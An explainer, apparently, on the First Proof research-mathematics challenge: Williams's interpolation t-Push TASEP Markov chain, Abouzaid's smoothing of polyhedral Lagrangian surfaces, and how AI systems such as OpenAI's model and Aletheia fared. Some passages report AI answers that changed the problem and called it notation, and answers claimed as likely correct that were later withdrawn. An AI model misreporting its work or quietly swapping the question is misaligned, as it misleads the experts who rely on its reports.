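Question 3 concerns a partition $\lambda$ with distinct labels that include 0 but not 1, such as (4, 3, 2, 0). Williams asks whether there is a nontrivial Markov chain on the arrangements of $\lambda$ in which each arrangement $\mu$ has stationary probability $F^*_\mu/P^*_\lambda$ at $q=1$. Williams uses "nontrivial" to mean that the transition probabilities should be described without using the polynomials $F^*_\mu$.

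Without this condition, a standard method from statistics, the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, would answer the question immediately. It proposes a random change, such as swapping two labels. If the new arrangement is at least as probable as the old one under the desired distribution, the chain accepts the change. Otherwise, it accepts with a probability equal to the new arrangement's probability divided by the old one's. For example, if the desired probabilities of two states are 1/3 and 2/3, the chain always moves from the first to the second, and moves back with probability 1/2. The method works for any distribution, so it gives no insight into this one. Williams wanted rules like those of the t-Push TASEP, where the polynomials appear only when one works out the long-run behaviour.

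### The interpolation t-Push TASEP

In the solution printed by Abouzaid and colleagues, Houcine Ben Dali and Williams construct such a chain for $0<t<1$ and every $x_i$ above $1/t^{n-1}$. Each step has three parts:

1. **The bell.** One site rings. The probability that it is site $j$ is proportional to
$$\prod_{k<j}\Bigl(x_k-\frac1{t^{n-2}}\Bigr)\prod_{k>j}\Bigl(x_k-\frac1{t^{n-1}}\Bigr).$$
2. **The first round of displacements.** The particle at site $j$ starts a cascade, exactly as in the t-Push TASEP. At the end, site $j$ is empty.
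3. **The second round.** The vacancy at site $j$ goes to site 1 and travels clockwise towards $j$ as if it were a particle. At each site $k$ before $j$, the traveller either passes or takes the place of the particle there, which then becomes the traveller. The last traveller settles at site $j$.

In the second round, the probability of taking the place at site $k$ is

$$\frac{(1-t)\,x_k}{x_k-t^{-(n-2)}}\ \text{ for a stronger traveller,}\qquad \frac{(1-t)\,t^{-(n-1)}}{x_k-t^{-(n-2)}}\ \text{ otherwise.}$$

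So a weak particle can displace a strong one, which is impossible in the first round. The second round does not change the sites after $j$, because no traveller goes past $j$.

For example, take four sites with $t=1/2$ and every $x_k$ equal to 12. The bell rings at sites 1 to 4 with probabilities 1/15, 2/15, 4/15 and 8/15. Suppose the arrangement is (3, 2, 4, 0) and the bell rings at site 3. With probability 2/7, particle 4 passes the empty site and displaces particle 3 at site 1. Particle 3 then displaces particle 2 at site 2 with probability 2/3. In that case, particle 2 has to go to the empty site, and the first round ends with (4, 3, 0, 2).

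In the second round, the vacancy starts at site 1 and displaces particle 4 with probability 1/2. Particle 4 is stronger than particle 3, which is at site 2, so it displaces particle 3 with probability 3/4. Particle 3 then settles at site 3. The new arrangement is (0, 4, 3, 2).

When the $x_k$ are very large, the vacancy almost never displaces anything, so the second round has no effect. The probability that the bell rings at site $j$ becomes proportional to $1/x_j$, and the process turns into the ordinary t-Push TASEP.

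### A complete example with two sites

Let $\lambda=(2,0)$, $t=1/2$ and $x_1=x_2=3$. The bell rings at site 1 with probability 1/3 and at site 2 with probability 2/3. In the second round, the vacancy displaces a particle at site 1 with probability 1/2.

From (2, 0), a bell at site 1 sends the particle to site 2, and there is no second round to bring it back. A bell at site 2 does nothing in the first round, because the site is empty, but in the second round the vacancy takes site 1 with probability 1/2 and pushes the particle to site 2. The chain therefore moves to (0, 2) with probability

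$$\frac13+\frac23\cdot\frac12=\frac23.$$

From (0, 2), a bell at site 1 changes nothing. A bell at site 2 sends the particle to site 1, where it stays if the vacancy passes it. The chain therefore moves to (2, 0) with probability $\frac23\cdot\frac12=\frac13$. The transition probabilities match those of the chain with states A and B above, so the stationary probabilities are 1/3 for (2, 0) and 2/3 for (0, 2).

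The polynomials agree, since at $q=1$ the ratio of $F^*_{(2,0)}$ to $F^*_{(0,2)}$ is $(x_1-1/t):(x_2-1)$, which is $1:2$. Their values are 3 and 6, and $P^*_{(2,0)}$ is 9. In an earlier paper, Ben Dali and Williams compute $F^*_{(0,2)}$ from 15 signed multiline queues, which they group into six diagrams. With these values of $t$ and $x_i$, each diagram contributes 1.

### The proof

Removing the bottom layers of a signed multiline queue leaves a smaller one, which gives a recursion for $F^*$ at $q=1$. Write $\eta^-$ for the arrangement $\eta$ with 1 subtracted from every positive label. Then

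$$F^*_\nu=\sum_\eta F^*_{\eta^-}\sum_\kappa a^\eta_\kappa\,c^\kappa_\nu,$$

where $a^\eta_\kappa$ is the weight of an ordinary layer with top row $\eta$ and bottom row $\kappa$, and $c^\kappa_\nu$ is the weight of a signed layer from $\kappa$ to $\nu$. Diagrams with only two rows, like these layers, are two-line queues.

The ordinary layer corresponds to the first round. A particle stays where it is if its ball's partner is directly below, and otherwise moves to the partner's column. Ayyer and colleagues had proved that $a^\eta_\kappa$ equals the probability that the cascade turns $\eta$ into $\kappa$, given that the bell rings at the site that is empty in $\kappa$.

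The signed layer corresponds to the second round. Some of its weights are negative and so can't be probabilities, so Ben Dali and Williams first combine all the signed diagrams that differ only in their signs. A ball in column $k$ with its own label below it can have either sign, and the two contributions add up to $x_k-1/t^{n-1}$. A ball above a stronger ball must be positive and contributes $x_k$. A ball above a weaker ball or an empty place must be negative, but its pairing carries another minus sign, so it contributes $1/t^{n-1}$. All three contributions are positive, and dividing them by the matching factors in the bell formula and including the weights of the pairings gives the probabilities of passing and displacing in the second round.

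Let $e^*$ be the sum of the products in the bell formula over all sites, which is 3 in the two-site example. The inner sum in the recursion is then $e^*$ times the probability $\mathbb P(\eta,\nu)$ that the chain moves from $\eta$ to $\nu$ in one step.

The remaining ingredient is a factorisation. At $q=1$, $P^*_\lambda$ is a product with one factor for each of the numbers $1,2,\dots,\lambda_1$, where $\lambda_1$ is the largest label. The factor for $i$ depends only on how many labels are at least $i$. Subtracting 1 from every positive label removes one factor, and the same factor relates the individual polynomials, so $F^*_\eta=e^*F^*_{\eta^-}$. In the example this is $3=3\times1$ for (2, 0) and $6=3\times2$ for (0, 2). Substituting into the recursion gives

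$$F^*_\nu=\sum_\eta F^*_\eta\,\mathbb P(\eta,\nu),$$

which means that one step of the chain leaves these proportions unchanged. Dividing by their sum, $P^*_\lambda$, turns them into probabilities.

The proof uses every restriction on $\lambda$. The labels are all different, so there is at most one way to pair the balls in two given rows, and each layer describes a single sequence of displacements. No label is 1, so subtracting 1 never turns a particle into a vacancy, and $\eta^-$ still determines $\eta$. Exactly one label is 0, so $n-1$ labels are positive, which makes the factor removed by the subtraction equal to the total $e^*$ from the bell formula.

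### The finished paper

The reference solution does not fully prove the relation between the individual polynomials. It depends on a theorem whose proof, according to the solution, is essentially the same as that of its counterpart for ordinary ASEP polynomials. The details are in the appendices of Ben Dali and Williams (2026), *A probabilistic interpretation for interpolation Macdonald polynomials*, dated 17 February, four days after the reference solutions came out. As with Srivastava's question, the result is a main theorem of its paper, although Question 3 asks only for a special case.

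The full theorem covers every partition with at least one 0, including those with repeated labels. (If there is no 0, subtracting the smallest label from every label produces one.) The proof merges labels. For instance, relabelling 4, 3, 2 and 0 as 2, 1, 1 and 0 turns the chain for (4, 3, 2, 0) into the chain for (2, 1, 1, 0). The probability of each new arrangement is the total probability of the old arrangements that turn into it, and the polynomials obey a matching rule.

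When the labels are only 0 and 1, the stationary distribution has an explicit formula. If $S$ is the set of occupied sites, its probability is proportional to

$$\prod_{i\in S}\Bigl(x_i-\frac{t^{\,m_i}}{t^{\,n-1}}\Bigr),$$

where $m_i$ is the number of empty sites before $i$. From this, Ben Dali and Williams get the probability of finding a particle at the first or last site. By merging labels, they also get the probability that the first site holds a particle with a given label.

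They also explain why there is no straightforward version for the exclusion process, where every $x_i$ is 1. At that value the $F^*_\mu$ are not always positive. For example, $F^*_{(1,0)}$ is $1-1/t$, which is negative when $t$ is below 1. The interpolation polynomials also lack the rotational symmetry of the ordinary ones. In the two-site example, the particle spends twice as long at site 2 as at site 1 even though $x_1=x_2$. Ben Dali and Williams would like to find equations that characterise the $F^*_\mu$ and reduce to the known equations for the ordinary ASEP polynomials when one keeps only the terms of highest degree, but they have left this open.

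### The internal tests

According to Williams's comments in Abouzaid et al., the best answers used the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm. These answers gave a Markov chain with the right stationary distribution, but its transition probabilities came from the polynomials $F^*_\mu$, which the question rules out. Some answers replaced the polynomials with the signed multiline queue formula. Williams counted this as a slight variant of the same trivial solution, since the formula is another way to write the polynomials.

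Other answers changed the problem by replacing the interpolation polynomials with the ordinary ones, and gave the t-Push TASEP as the solution. A public attempt in *A First Proof Sprint* did the same and attributed the difference to notation. But the difference changes the stationary distribution, as the two-site example shows. When $x_1=x_2$, the t-Push TASEP is symmetric in the two sites and spends half its time in each arrangement, whereas the question requires 1/3 and 2/3.

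It was easy to guess that the answer was yes. In October 2025, Ben Dali and Williams had announced in the introduction to their paper on signed multiline queues that an interpolation version of the t-Push TASEP result would follow and would use the recursive structure of the queues. The 2024 paper also provided a model for the proof. But neither paper contained the second round of displacements, and none of the answers Williams describes contained an equivalent.

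## Abouzaid's question on smoothing polyhedral surfaces (Question 8)

Mohammed Abouzaid asks whether certain surfaces made of flat faces in four-dimensional space can be smoothed while remaining Lagrangian, a condition from symplectic geometry that every face satisfies. The condition restricts how the smoothed surface may bend. Rounding off a cube is easy because its surface has no such restriction.

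### Lagrangian surfaces

Symplectic geometry comes from mechanics. The state of a particle on a line is a position $q$ and a momentum $p$, so it is a point in a plane. The energy $H(q,p)$ determines how the state changes:

$$\frac{dq}{dt}=\frac{\partial H}{\partial p},\qquad \frac{dp}{dt}=-\frac{\partial H}{\partial q}.$$

This motion preserves area. For a free particle of mass 1, the state $(q,p)$ moves to $(q+tp,\,p)$ after time $t$, so a square of states becomes a parallelogram of the same area.

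A particle in a plane has two position coordinates, $q_1$ and $q_2$, and two momenta, $p_1$ and $p_2$, so its states form a four-dimensional space. A small parallelogram in this space has one projection onto the $(p_1,q_1)$-plane and another onto the $(p_2,q_2)$-plane. The motion preserves the sum of the signed areas of these projections. This sum is the symplectic form $\omega$, and a surface is Lagrangian if $\omega$ is zero for every parallelogram tangent to it. For example, the plane of all momenta at one fixed position is Lagrangian, because both its projections are lines. The $(p_1,q_1)$-plane is not Lagrangian, because $\omega$ of a parallelogram in it is the parallelogram's own signed area.

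A Hamiltonian isotopy moves a surface by equations like those above, where $H$ can be any smooth function and may change with time. It keeps Lagrangian surfaces Lagrangian and, for each loop on the surface, preserves the total signed area enclosed by the loop's two shadows.

Symplectic topologists usually want to classify Lagrangian surfaces up to Hamiltonian isotopy. This was still an open problem in 2018, even for tori in four-dimensional space, according to *Discrete geometry and isotropic surfaces* (Jauberteau, Rollin and Tapie, 2018). The paper describes two known types, product tori and Chekanov tori, and a conjecture that there are no others.

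### Why computers need flat faces

A computer can store a surface with triangular faces exactly, as a list of four coordinates for each vertex. A triangle with corners $a$, $b$ and $c$ is Lagrangian when $\omega(b-a,\,c-a)=0$, so finding a polyhedral Lagrangian surface means solving one quadratic equation per face. Jauberteau and his co-authors suggested studying the classification of tori in this finite form. They had wanted to simulate how Lagrangian surfaces evolve but had almost no polyhedral examples to start from, so they wrote a program that gradually deforms a mesh into a Lagrangian one. In their experiments, it seemed to converge quickly from any starting mesh.

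Flat faces have already proved useful in a neighbouring subject, the study of motion on the boundary of a convex body. *Computing Reeb dynamics on 4d convex polytopes* (2020) replaces the smooth motion with a combinatorial one on the faces of a polytope. Chaidez (2024), in *Computational methods in Reeb dynamics*, says that he and Michael Hutchings tested several conjectures with such methods. Pazit Haim-Kislev and Yaron Ostrover later used these methods to find a counterexample to Viterbo's conjecture, which had been a major open problem.

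Abouzaid has a similar plan for Lagrangian surfaces. The draft behind his reference solution is meant to develop a theory of polyhedral Lagrangians, so that computers can explore conjectures in symplectic topology. As of December 2026, the draft does not seem to be public.

Such experiments are informative only if polyhedral surfaces correspond to smooth ones. In *Polyhedral approximation by Lagrangian and isotropic tori*, Rollin (2020) proved that every smooth Lagrangian torus without self-crossings in four-dimensional space has polyhedral Lagrangian tori arbitrarily close to it, in both position and tangent direction. Jauberteau and colleagues had listed the converse, going from polyhedral to smooth, as an open question. If the converse failed, a computer might find a polyhedral surface with no smooth counterpart, which would not be evidence for or against the original conjecture.

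### A torus made from two squares

The product of a square outline in the $(p_1,q_1)$-plane and another in the $(p_2,q_2)$-plane consists of all points whose first pair of coordinates lies on the first outline and whose second pair lies on the second. It is a torus with 16 vertices, 32 edges and 16 faces. Each vertex is a pair of corners, one from each square. Two sides meet at each corner, so four faces meet at each vertex.

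Alfieri and Novak (2026), in *Research Report*, give a short proof that products of polygons are Lagrangian. Each face is the product of a side of one polygon and a side of the other. Its projection onto either plane is a line segment, so both projected areas are zero.

To smooth the torus, we can round the corners of both squares and take the product of the resulting curves. The product is again Lagrangian, for the same reason. But replacing the corners of a square of side 1 with arcs of radius $r$ removes an area of about $0.86\,r^2$. The area enclosed by a loop around the torus therefore varies with $r$, and a Hamiltonian isotopy cannot change that area. To restore the area of each rounded square to 1, we have to scale it up slightly, by about 0.4% when $r=0.1$. This enlargement shrinks to zero as $r$ does, and the smooth tori converge to the polyhedral one.

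### The question and the number four

A polyhedral Lagrangian surface $K$ has finitely many flat faces, all Lagrangian, and is a topological surface, so it never crosses itself or branches. Suppose exactly four faces meet at every vertex. Abouzaid asks whether there must be smooth Lagrangian surfaces $K_t$, for $0<t\le1$, that form a Hamiltonian isotopy and deform continuously into $K$ as $t$ goes to zero, and the answer is yes.

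At least four faces must meet at a vertex to form a real corner. With three faces, $\omega$ would be zero on every pair of edge directions at the vertex. In four dimensions, this forces all three directions to lie in one plane, so the vertex would be flat.

A vertex where many faces meet might be knotted. A small sphere around the vertex meets the surface in a closed curve with one arc per face. Alfieri and Novak note that if this curve is a trefoil knot, for example, no smooth disc can replace the vertex. A knot needs at least six straight pieces, so a vertex where four faces meet cannot be knotted.

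### Every vertex has the same shape

The proof, printed by Abouzaid and colleagues, starts with linear algebra. Let $v_1,v_2,u_1,u_2$ be the directions of the edges at a vertex, in cyclic order. Neighbouring edges span a face, so $\omega$ is zero on every neighbouring pair. Only the opposite pairs remain, and after swapping and rescaling if necessary,

$$\omega(v_1,u_1)=\omega(v_2,u_2)=1 .$$

The coordinate directions of the four-dimensional space satisfy the same relations, so a linear change of coordinates that preserves $\omega$ turns the vertex into a product of two corners, each consisting of the positive $p$-axis and the positive $q$-axis of a plane. Every such vertex therefore looks like the vertices of the torus above.

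The lemma excludes flat vertices but omits another exception. If $u_1$ points exactly opposite to $v_1$, the four faces may form two half-planes that meet along a straight crease, and $\omega(v_1,u_1)$ is zero. The omission is harmless because the argument for edges covers such a vertex.

### Smoothings as functions

To describe a rounded corner, put $s=p-q$ and $r=(p+q)/2$, which are again area-preserving coordinates. The corner is now the graph of $r=|s|/2$, and every line on which $s$ is constant crosses it exactly once. The hyperbola $pq=\varepsilon^2/4$ rounds the corner, and its equation becomes $r=\frac12\sqrt{s^2+\varepsilon^2}$. Its height above the corner is

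$$f'(s)=\tfrac12\sqrt{s^2+\varepsilon^2}-\tfrac12|s|,$$

which is never more than $\varepsilon/2$.

At $s=0$ the slope of this height drops from 1/2 to −1/2. This drop is needed to cancel the jump in the corner's slope from −1/2 to 1/2 and leave a smooth curve. Abouzaid calls $f$ a smoothing function if its kinks exactly cancel those of the surface.

At a vertex in four dimensions, the plane $L$ given by $p_1=q_1$ and $p_2=q_2$ replaces these lines. Each translate of $L$ crosses the vertex surface exactly once. A smoothing function now depends on two variables, and its two partial derivatives give the distances to move along $L$. The new surface is Lagrangian because the function's mixed second derivatives are equal, which makes the shadow areas cancel.

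### From the vertices to the whole surface

Different vertices generally need different changes of coordinates, so no single plane $L$ works everywhere. Abouzaid therefore chooses a Lagrangian plane $L_z$ through each point $z$ of $K$. Near each vertex he uses translates of one plane, then extends the choice along the edges and across the faces.

This extension is possible partly because the planes chosen at the two ends of an edge can always be connected. Along an edge, the surface looks like a line multiplied by a corner, and the main condition on $L_z$ is that a certain line in the plane of the corner has positive slope. Any positive slope can change continuously into any other while staying positive. Inside a face, $L_z$ only has to be transverse to the face, meaning the two planes meet in a single point. The Lagrangian planes with this property correspond to symmetric 2 × 2 matrices,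 so they also form a space without gaps or holes. Near an edge, Abouzaid also requires the planes on both sides to be translates of those along the edge, which gives $K$ consistent smooth coordinates across the crease.

Planes that are not parallel may meet, but only at some distance from $K$. The smoothing has to stay closer to $K$ than that, so the smoothing function needs a small derivative. Abouzaid confines the smoothing to a strip of width about $\varepsilon$ around the edges, where a derivative of about $\varepsilon$ is enough to produce the full kink, as in the hyperbola example. Multiplying $f$ by a small number would not work, because it would also shrink the kinks.

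The remaining step is to glue the local smoothings together. Let $f_\alpha$ be smoothing functions on overlapping patches of $K$, and let $\rho_\alpha$ be smooth weights that add to 1 at every point. Then $\sum\rho_\alpha f_\alpha$ is a weighted average of functions that all have the right kinks, so it has the right kinks too. Averaging also gives a path between any two global smoothing functions $f_0$ and $f_1$, because $(1-t)f_0+tf_1$ is a smoothing function for every $t$ between 0 and 1. Abouzaid takes a sequence of smoothings that approach $K$, joins each to the next in this way, and smooths the resulting path to get the family $K_t$.

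This path is Hamiltonian because each displacement comes from the derivative of a function defined on the whole surface. In the example with squares, $f$ must return to its starting value after one trip around the outline, so $f'$ averages zero. The rounded square is enlarged so that the curve gains as much area along the sides as it loses at the corners.

### What the theorem allows

Averaging also shows that, for a given choice of the planes $L_z$, all sufficiently small smoothings are related by Hamiltonian isotopies. A computer could therefore use $K$ to represent one Hamiltonian isotopy class of smooth surfaces.

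The theorem also extends known restrictions on smooth surfaces to polyhedral ones. An octahedron has four faces at every vertex, as the theorem requires. If its six vertices could be placed in four-dimensional space so that all eight triangles were Lagrangian and the surface did not cross itself, smoothing it would give a smooth Lagrangian sphere, but no such sphere exists in four-dimensional space. The Lagrangian condition gives one quadratic equation per triangle, in the 24 coordinates of the vertices. Every solution of these eight equations therefore gives an octahedron that collapses or intersects itself somewhere.

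The condition on the number of faces is restrictive, since a torus made of triangles has an average of six faces at each vertex. Jauberteau and colleagues build their triangular surfaces from a grid of quadrilaterals, dividing each into four triangles by adding a new vertex. Four faces meet at each new vertex but eight meet at each original one, so Abouzaid's theorem does not cover these surfaces.

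### The internal tests

The best two answers in the internal tests both found the local smoothing at a vertex, using essentially the same linear algebra as the reference solution. They then tried to glue the pieces together. Abouzaid knew there had to be a gap before he located it, because the answers put each vertex and each edge into a standard position by a change of coordinates without asking whether these changes were compatible. (For the torus made from squares they are, since the same two planes serve everywhere.)

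One answer claimed that the edges and vertices have disjoint neighbourhoods, which is impossible because every edge ends at a vertex. The answer to the prompt that discouraged web searches began by modifying the surface near the vertices. This changed its shape near the edges, so the standard smoothing for edges no longer applied. *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously* (Feng, Jung and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts later disagreed about the same step when judging a public attempt by Google DeepMind.

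Abouzaid thinks the changes of coordinates needed to repair these answers would become "extremely burdensome" in any generalisation. He values his own proof because it avoids most of this work and because experts can readily extend it to other symplectic manifolds of any dimension. A symplectic manifold looks like the space of positions and momenta near every point (Auroux, 2026, *Lagrangian Floer theory*). It generally has no single set of position and momentum coordinates that covers the whole space, so a method that depends little on coordinates is especially useful.

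## What AI systems made of the ten questions after their release

Anyone could try the ten questions before the reference solutions came out on the night of 13 February 2026. Professors and undergraduates posted purported proofs. Abouzaid said in *First Proof is AI's toughest math test yet. The results are mixed* (Howlett, 2026) that the team had not expected so much activity or so much effort from AI companies. Howlett judged the vast majority of the submissions to be convincing nonsense.

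The First Proof team did not grade any of the AI systems' answers. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) calls the February round an informal experiment. Participants ran their own systems, nobody verified that the systems had worked without human help, and judgements of correctness came from discussion on an online forum. The most detailed public records are of the attempts by OpenAI and Google DeepMind, whose system is called Aletheia. The table gives OpenAI's assessment of its own answers as of 20 February and the verdicts of experts Google DeepMind consulted on two runs of Aletheia, A and B.

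| Question | OpenAI | Aletheia A | Aletheia B | Experts accepting the better Aletheia answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Not claimed | No answer | No answer | – |
| 2 | Claimed, then withdrawn | Correct | Correct | 4 of 4 |
| 3 | Not claimed | No answer | No answer | – |
| 4 | Probably correct | No answer | No answer | – |
| 5 | Probably correct | Correct | Misread the question | 4 of 4 |
| 6 | Probably correct | No answer | No answer | – |
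| 7 | Not claimed | Critically flawed | Correct | 3 of 3 |
| 8 | Not claimed | Inadequate | Correct, but disputed | 5 of 7 |
| 9 | Probably correct | Correct | Correct | 4 of 4 |
| 10 | Probably correct | Correct | Correct | 2 of 2 |

If all the favourable verdicts are right, the two companies together solved eight of the ten questions, all except Hairer's on the Φ⁴ measure and Williams's on Markov chains.

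### OpenAI's attempts

OpenAI posted an internal model's attempts at all ten questions at midnight Pacific time, as the answers came out. The model was still in training. In OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), the researcher James Lee explains that the company was training it to reason more rigorously and for many hours at a time. Over the first weekend, the model solved Questions 9 and 10, the same two that public models had solved in the internal tests. By OpenAI's estimate, later versions solved at least three more, including Question 6 and, two days after that, Question 4. Because the solutions came from different versions, there may be no single version that could have solved all five.

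The staff sometimes suggested that a new version of the model retry a strategy that had looked promising in an earlier attempt. For some questions, they asked the model to expand parts of a proof after experts had commented on it, or chose the best of several attempts. They also passed drafts between the model and ChatGPT for checking, formatting and style. OpenAI described this as "limited human supervision" and acknowledged that a properly controlled evaluation would have been cleaner.

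First Proof's rules excluded human input "for any mathematical idea or content". Michael Harris, the Columbia mathematician who published Kolda's essay in his newsletter, wrote in his introduction that OpenAI's suggestions were strictly against the rules. He has a good case about the strategies, since deciding which one deserves another try is a mathematical judgement. Requests for more detail are harder to classify, because referees also make them of human authors. The First Proof team had asked participants to share complete transcripts if possible. OpenAI instead added an appendix of prompt patterns and examples meant to simulate its interactions, so outsiders can't tell how much the suggestions contributed.

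On the day of the release, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that six of the ten attempts had "a high chance of being correct". Howlett reported the same day that mathematicians had pointed to possible gaps in at least one of the six. By 20 February, OpenAI had read the team's comments and other mathematicians' analyses and decided that its answer to Question 2 was wrong. It stood by Questions 4, 5, 6, 9 and 10, and said several other attempts were still under review.

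### Aletheia's attempts

Aletheia is a research agent built on Gemini 3 Deep Think, in which one component writes a proof and another checks it. Feng and colleagues pasted in the questions unchanged. A fixed prompt then instructed Gemini to referee each answer and to accept it, reject it or write a corrected version. Gemini rejected an answer to Question 3, and its review led to revised answers to Questions 5 and 7. Nobody asked the system for clarification. The Google team emailed its answers to the First Proof team 52 minutes before the deadline, and Abouzaid later confirmed that they existed before the deadline.

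The team did use human judgement to choose between the two runs, which had different base models. Run A answered four questions correctly and run B five, counting the disputed answer to Question 8. The reported total of six comes from taking the better answer to each question. Feng and colleagues say that letting experts choose among attempts can be a huge advantage that has little to do with what the AI can do. Without an expert, a user could not have known which three of the twelve answers were wrong.

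Even experts needed time to tell whether an answer was correct. On the evening of the deadline, the Google team guessed that run B's answer to Question 7 was wrong, partly because it had arrived late and few of them knew the field. Three experts later agreed that it was correct. Three experts also approved run A's answer to Question 8 after a quick look, but on closer reading it turned out to have gaps in important places.

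Question 7 took Aletheia about ten times as much computation as the most demanding problems it had attempted before. Run A's answer relied on the same unjustified rule about Euler characteristics that had appeared in the internal tests.

Five of the seven experts who read run B's answer to Question 8 accepted it. The other two considered it incomplete, and some who accepted it found parts vague, but none of the seven found an error. Feng and colleagues concluded that the experts agreed about the mathematics but interpreted "publishable after minor revisions" differently. Aletheia solved either five or six questions, depending on how that phrase is read.

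Aletheia gave no answer to Questions 1, 3, 4 and 6, partly by design. Its developers think many mathematicians would accept a system that solves fewer problems if its answers were more reliable, because checking answers takes experts so much time.

Some of the experts in Google's evaluation had ties to the company. For *RMA*, Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2026) recruited a separate panel, whose members judged the answers without knowing which system had produced them. At least three experts read each answer, and it counted as correct or incorrect only if they all agreed. By this standard, three of OpenAI's answers were correct, three were incorrect and four were inconclusive. Five of Aletheia's six answers were correct, and the other was inconclusive.

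The panel also accepted eight answers from the researchers' own system, RMA. RMA keeps a record of unresolved gaps in a proof and returns to them over several rounds. It used Claude Opus 4.6, which got none of the ten right on its own. RMA ran after the reference solutions were public, so the researchers had to rule out copying. The model's training data ended in August 2025, and a person checked every web page before RMA could use it. RMA's score is strong evidence that repeated checking helps, but it didn't come from the February contest, and the researchers also recruited the judges. It is unclear from the totals alone whether Question 1 or Question 3 was among the eight.

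### Where the AI proofs took another route

Aletheia's proof for Question 2 starts as Nelson's does. It uses the same function $W$ and reduces the problem to finding a $V$ for which

$$\int_{\mathrm{GL}_n(\mathfrak o)}V(k)\,\psi(-Qk_{nn})\,dk\ne0 .$$

Nelson uses the functional equation of Godement and Jacquet to evaluate this integral for a particular $V$. Aletheia's proof is by contradiction. Let $V_0$ be the newvector of $\pi$, and suppose the integral is zero for every translate of $V_0$ by a matrix in $\mathrm{GL}_n(\mathfrak o)$. For each row $\eta$ of $n$ remainders modulo $p^m$, let $H(\eta)$ be the integral of $V_0$ over the matrices whose last row is congruent to $\eta$.

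Under the assumption, the Fourier transform of $H$ is zero at every frequency with an entry not divisible by $p$, so adding multiples of $p^{m-1}$ to the entries of $\eta$ does not change $H(\eta)$. At $\eta=(0,\dots,0,1)$, $H$ is the volume of $K_1(p^m)$, which is positive, so the sum of $H$ over all $p^n$ shifts of this row is positive too. But that sum is also the integral of $V_0$ over the larger group $K_1(p^{m-1})$. This integral must be zero, because otherwise averaging $V_0$ over the larger group would give a nonzero vector that the group fixes, and no such vector exists by the definition of the conductor.

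For the character modulo 5 in Nelson's section, $H$ is 1/4 at remainders 1 and 4, −1/4 at 2 and 3, and 0 at 0. If all the Gauss sums were zero, these five values would be equal.

Aletheia's argument is shorter than Nelson's and avoids the functional equation. Feng and colleagues considered it flawless except for two citations that needed exact theorem numbers. The argument proves that some translate works, but it does not identify the translate or show how large the integral is. Nelson's proof does both, and his intended application to moments needs a lower bound on the integral. Aletheia's proof therefore fully answers the question but is less useful for the research that prompted it.

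For Question 5, run A found essentially the reference proof and wrote out the details that the best internal answers had only sketched. Run B used an older definition of the slice filtration. The experts agreed that the question's wording was ambiguous but counted the use of the older definition as a misreading because modern usage differs.

On Question 10, run A went further than the improvement Kolda had found in the internal tests, where each iteration still had to go through all $q$ known entries. Run A added a preliminary calculation that makes the number of operations per iteration independent of $q$. One way to do this is to add up the $r\times r$ matrices $z^Tz$ for all the entries that share a sampling time, then use only the $n$ totals. In the example from Kolda's section, this takes about $10^7$ operations once and reduces each iteration from about $10^6$ operations to about $10^5$.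 Over 50 iterations, the total falls to roughly a quarter. The researchers Aryan Mokhtari and David Woodruff reached the same efficiency with the public version of Gemini 3 Deep Think by combining the best parts of several outputs by hand.

OpenAI's proof for Question 4 also used a different approach from the reference solution. The proof has been formalised in Lean, so its correctness no longer depends on expert opinion. For Question 6, one public proof colours the vertices so that each colour forms a light set, then takes the largest of these sets. Its best constant so far, 3/40, is about three times Spielman's.

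### What a solved lemma shows

In the First Proof paper, Abouzaid and colleagues describe their focus on proofs as a first step. They point out that recognising a lemma as a crucial step in a larger work takes significant effort. On this view, a system that proves the lemma has done one part of the job, and the other parts are at least as important. Abouzaid also had reservations about the style of the correct AI proofs. He told Howlett that they had "the flavor of 19th-century mathematics", while his colleagues are trying to build the mathematics of the 21st century.

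In Kolda's experience, an AI system can probably solve a problem if the solution is in its training data or on the web, and its chances improve the more common the general approach is. Her main complaint is that the systems cannot reliably identify the sources of their ideas. Even if developers fixed that, she thinks mathematicians would still have to supply judgement. Much of her own work is turning a client's vague problem into a precise one. She argues that a good collaborator may tell her she is asking the wrong question, whereas an AI system has no opinion about whether the question makes sense. She expects AI to change mathematical research permanently, as a powerful tool for people who care about the results.

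OpenAI considers novel research perhaps the most important way to evaluate the next generation of models. The company argues that ordinary benchmarks miss some of the hardest parts of research, such as sustaining a long argument, choosing the right abstractions, handling ambiguous statements and producing a proof that survives expert scrutiny. It also estimates that a university department with the right specialists could conceivably solve many of the ten problems in a week.

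OpenAI and the First Proof team disagree most about abstractions. The questions came with nearly all their definitions. Only Question 5 explicitly asked for a new one, and most of its ingredients had already been published. Solvers still had to choose some abstractions, as Spielman did when he shortened his barrier function. First Proof therefore tested whether systems could find the right tools for a given problem, but hardly tested whether they could develop a theory.

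Outside mathematicians had different reactions to the results. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto had expected two or three clearly correct answers from public models, which is about what the internal tests found. Scott Armstrong of Sorbonne University said colleagues were in shock and that the tools were already changing mathematics. Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate who had used AI to solve one of Paul Erdős's problems, was somewhat disappointed.

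In *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, Tao (2026) asks what mathematicians want from solved problems. In the past, solving a hard problem usually produced new techniques, trained students and improved understanding, so the number of solved problems was a reasonable proxy for progress. He worries that AI companies will pursue the proxy until it no longer tracks those benefits. After someone finds a proof, others still have to verify and explain it, accept it into the field and work it into the standard theory. Brust and Kolda did some of this when they traced the AI answers' main trick to earlier papers and built it into their own algorithm.

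Kolda's view that success depends on closely related literature fits Questions 9 and 10 well. It fits Question 2 less well, because Aletheia's argument differs from Nelson's at the decisive step. The next round of tests generally supported her view but also produced exceptions.

### New problems in June and October

For the second batch, the organisers ran all the tests themselves. They collected ten new problems from other mathematicians, with proofs of up to eight pages, and gave four systems 24 hours and no human help. Thirty experts refereed the answers without knowing which system had written them. An answer passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. A mathematical gap counted as minor if the referee would trust a specialist's correction without checking it.

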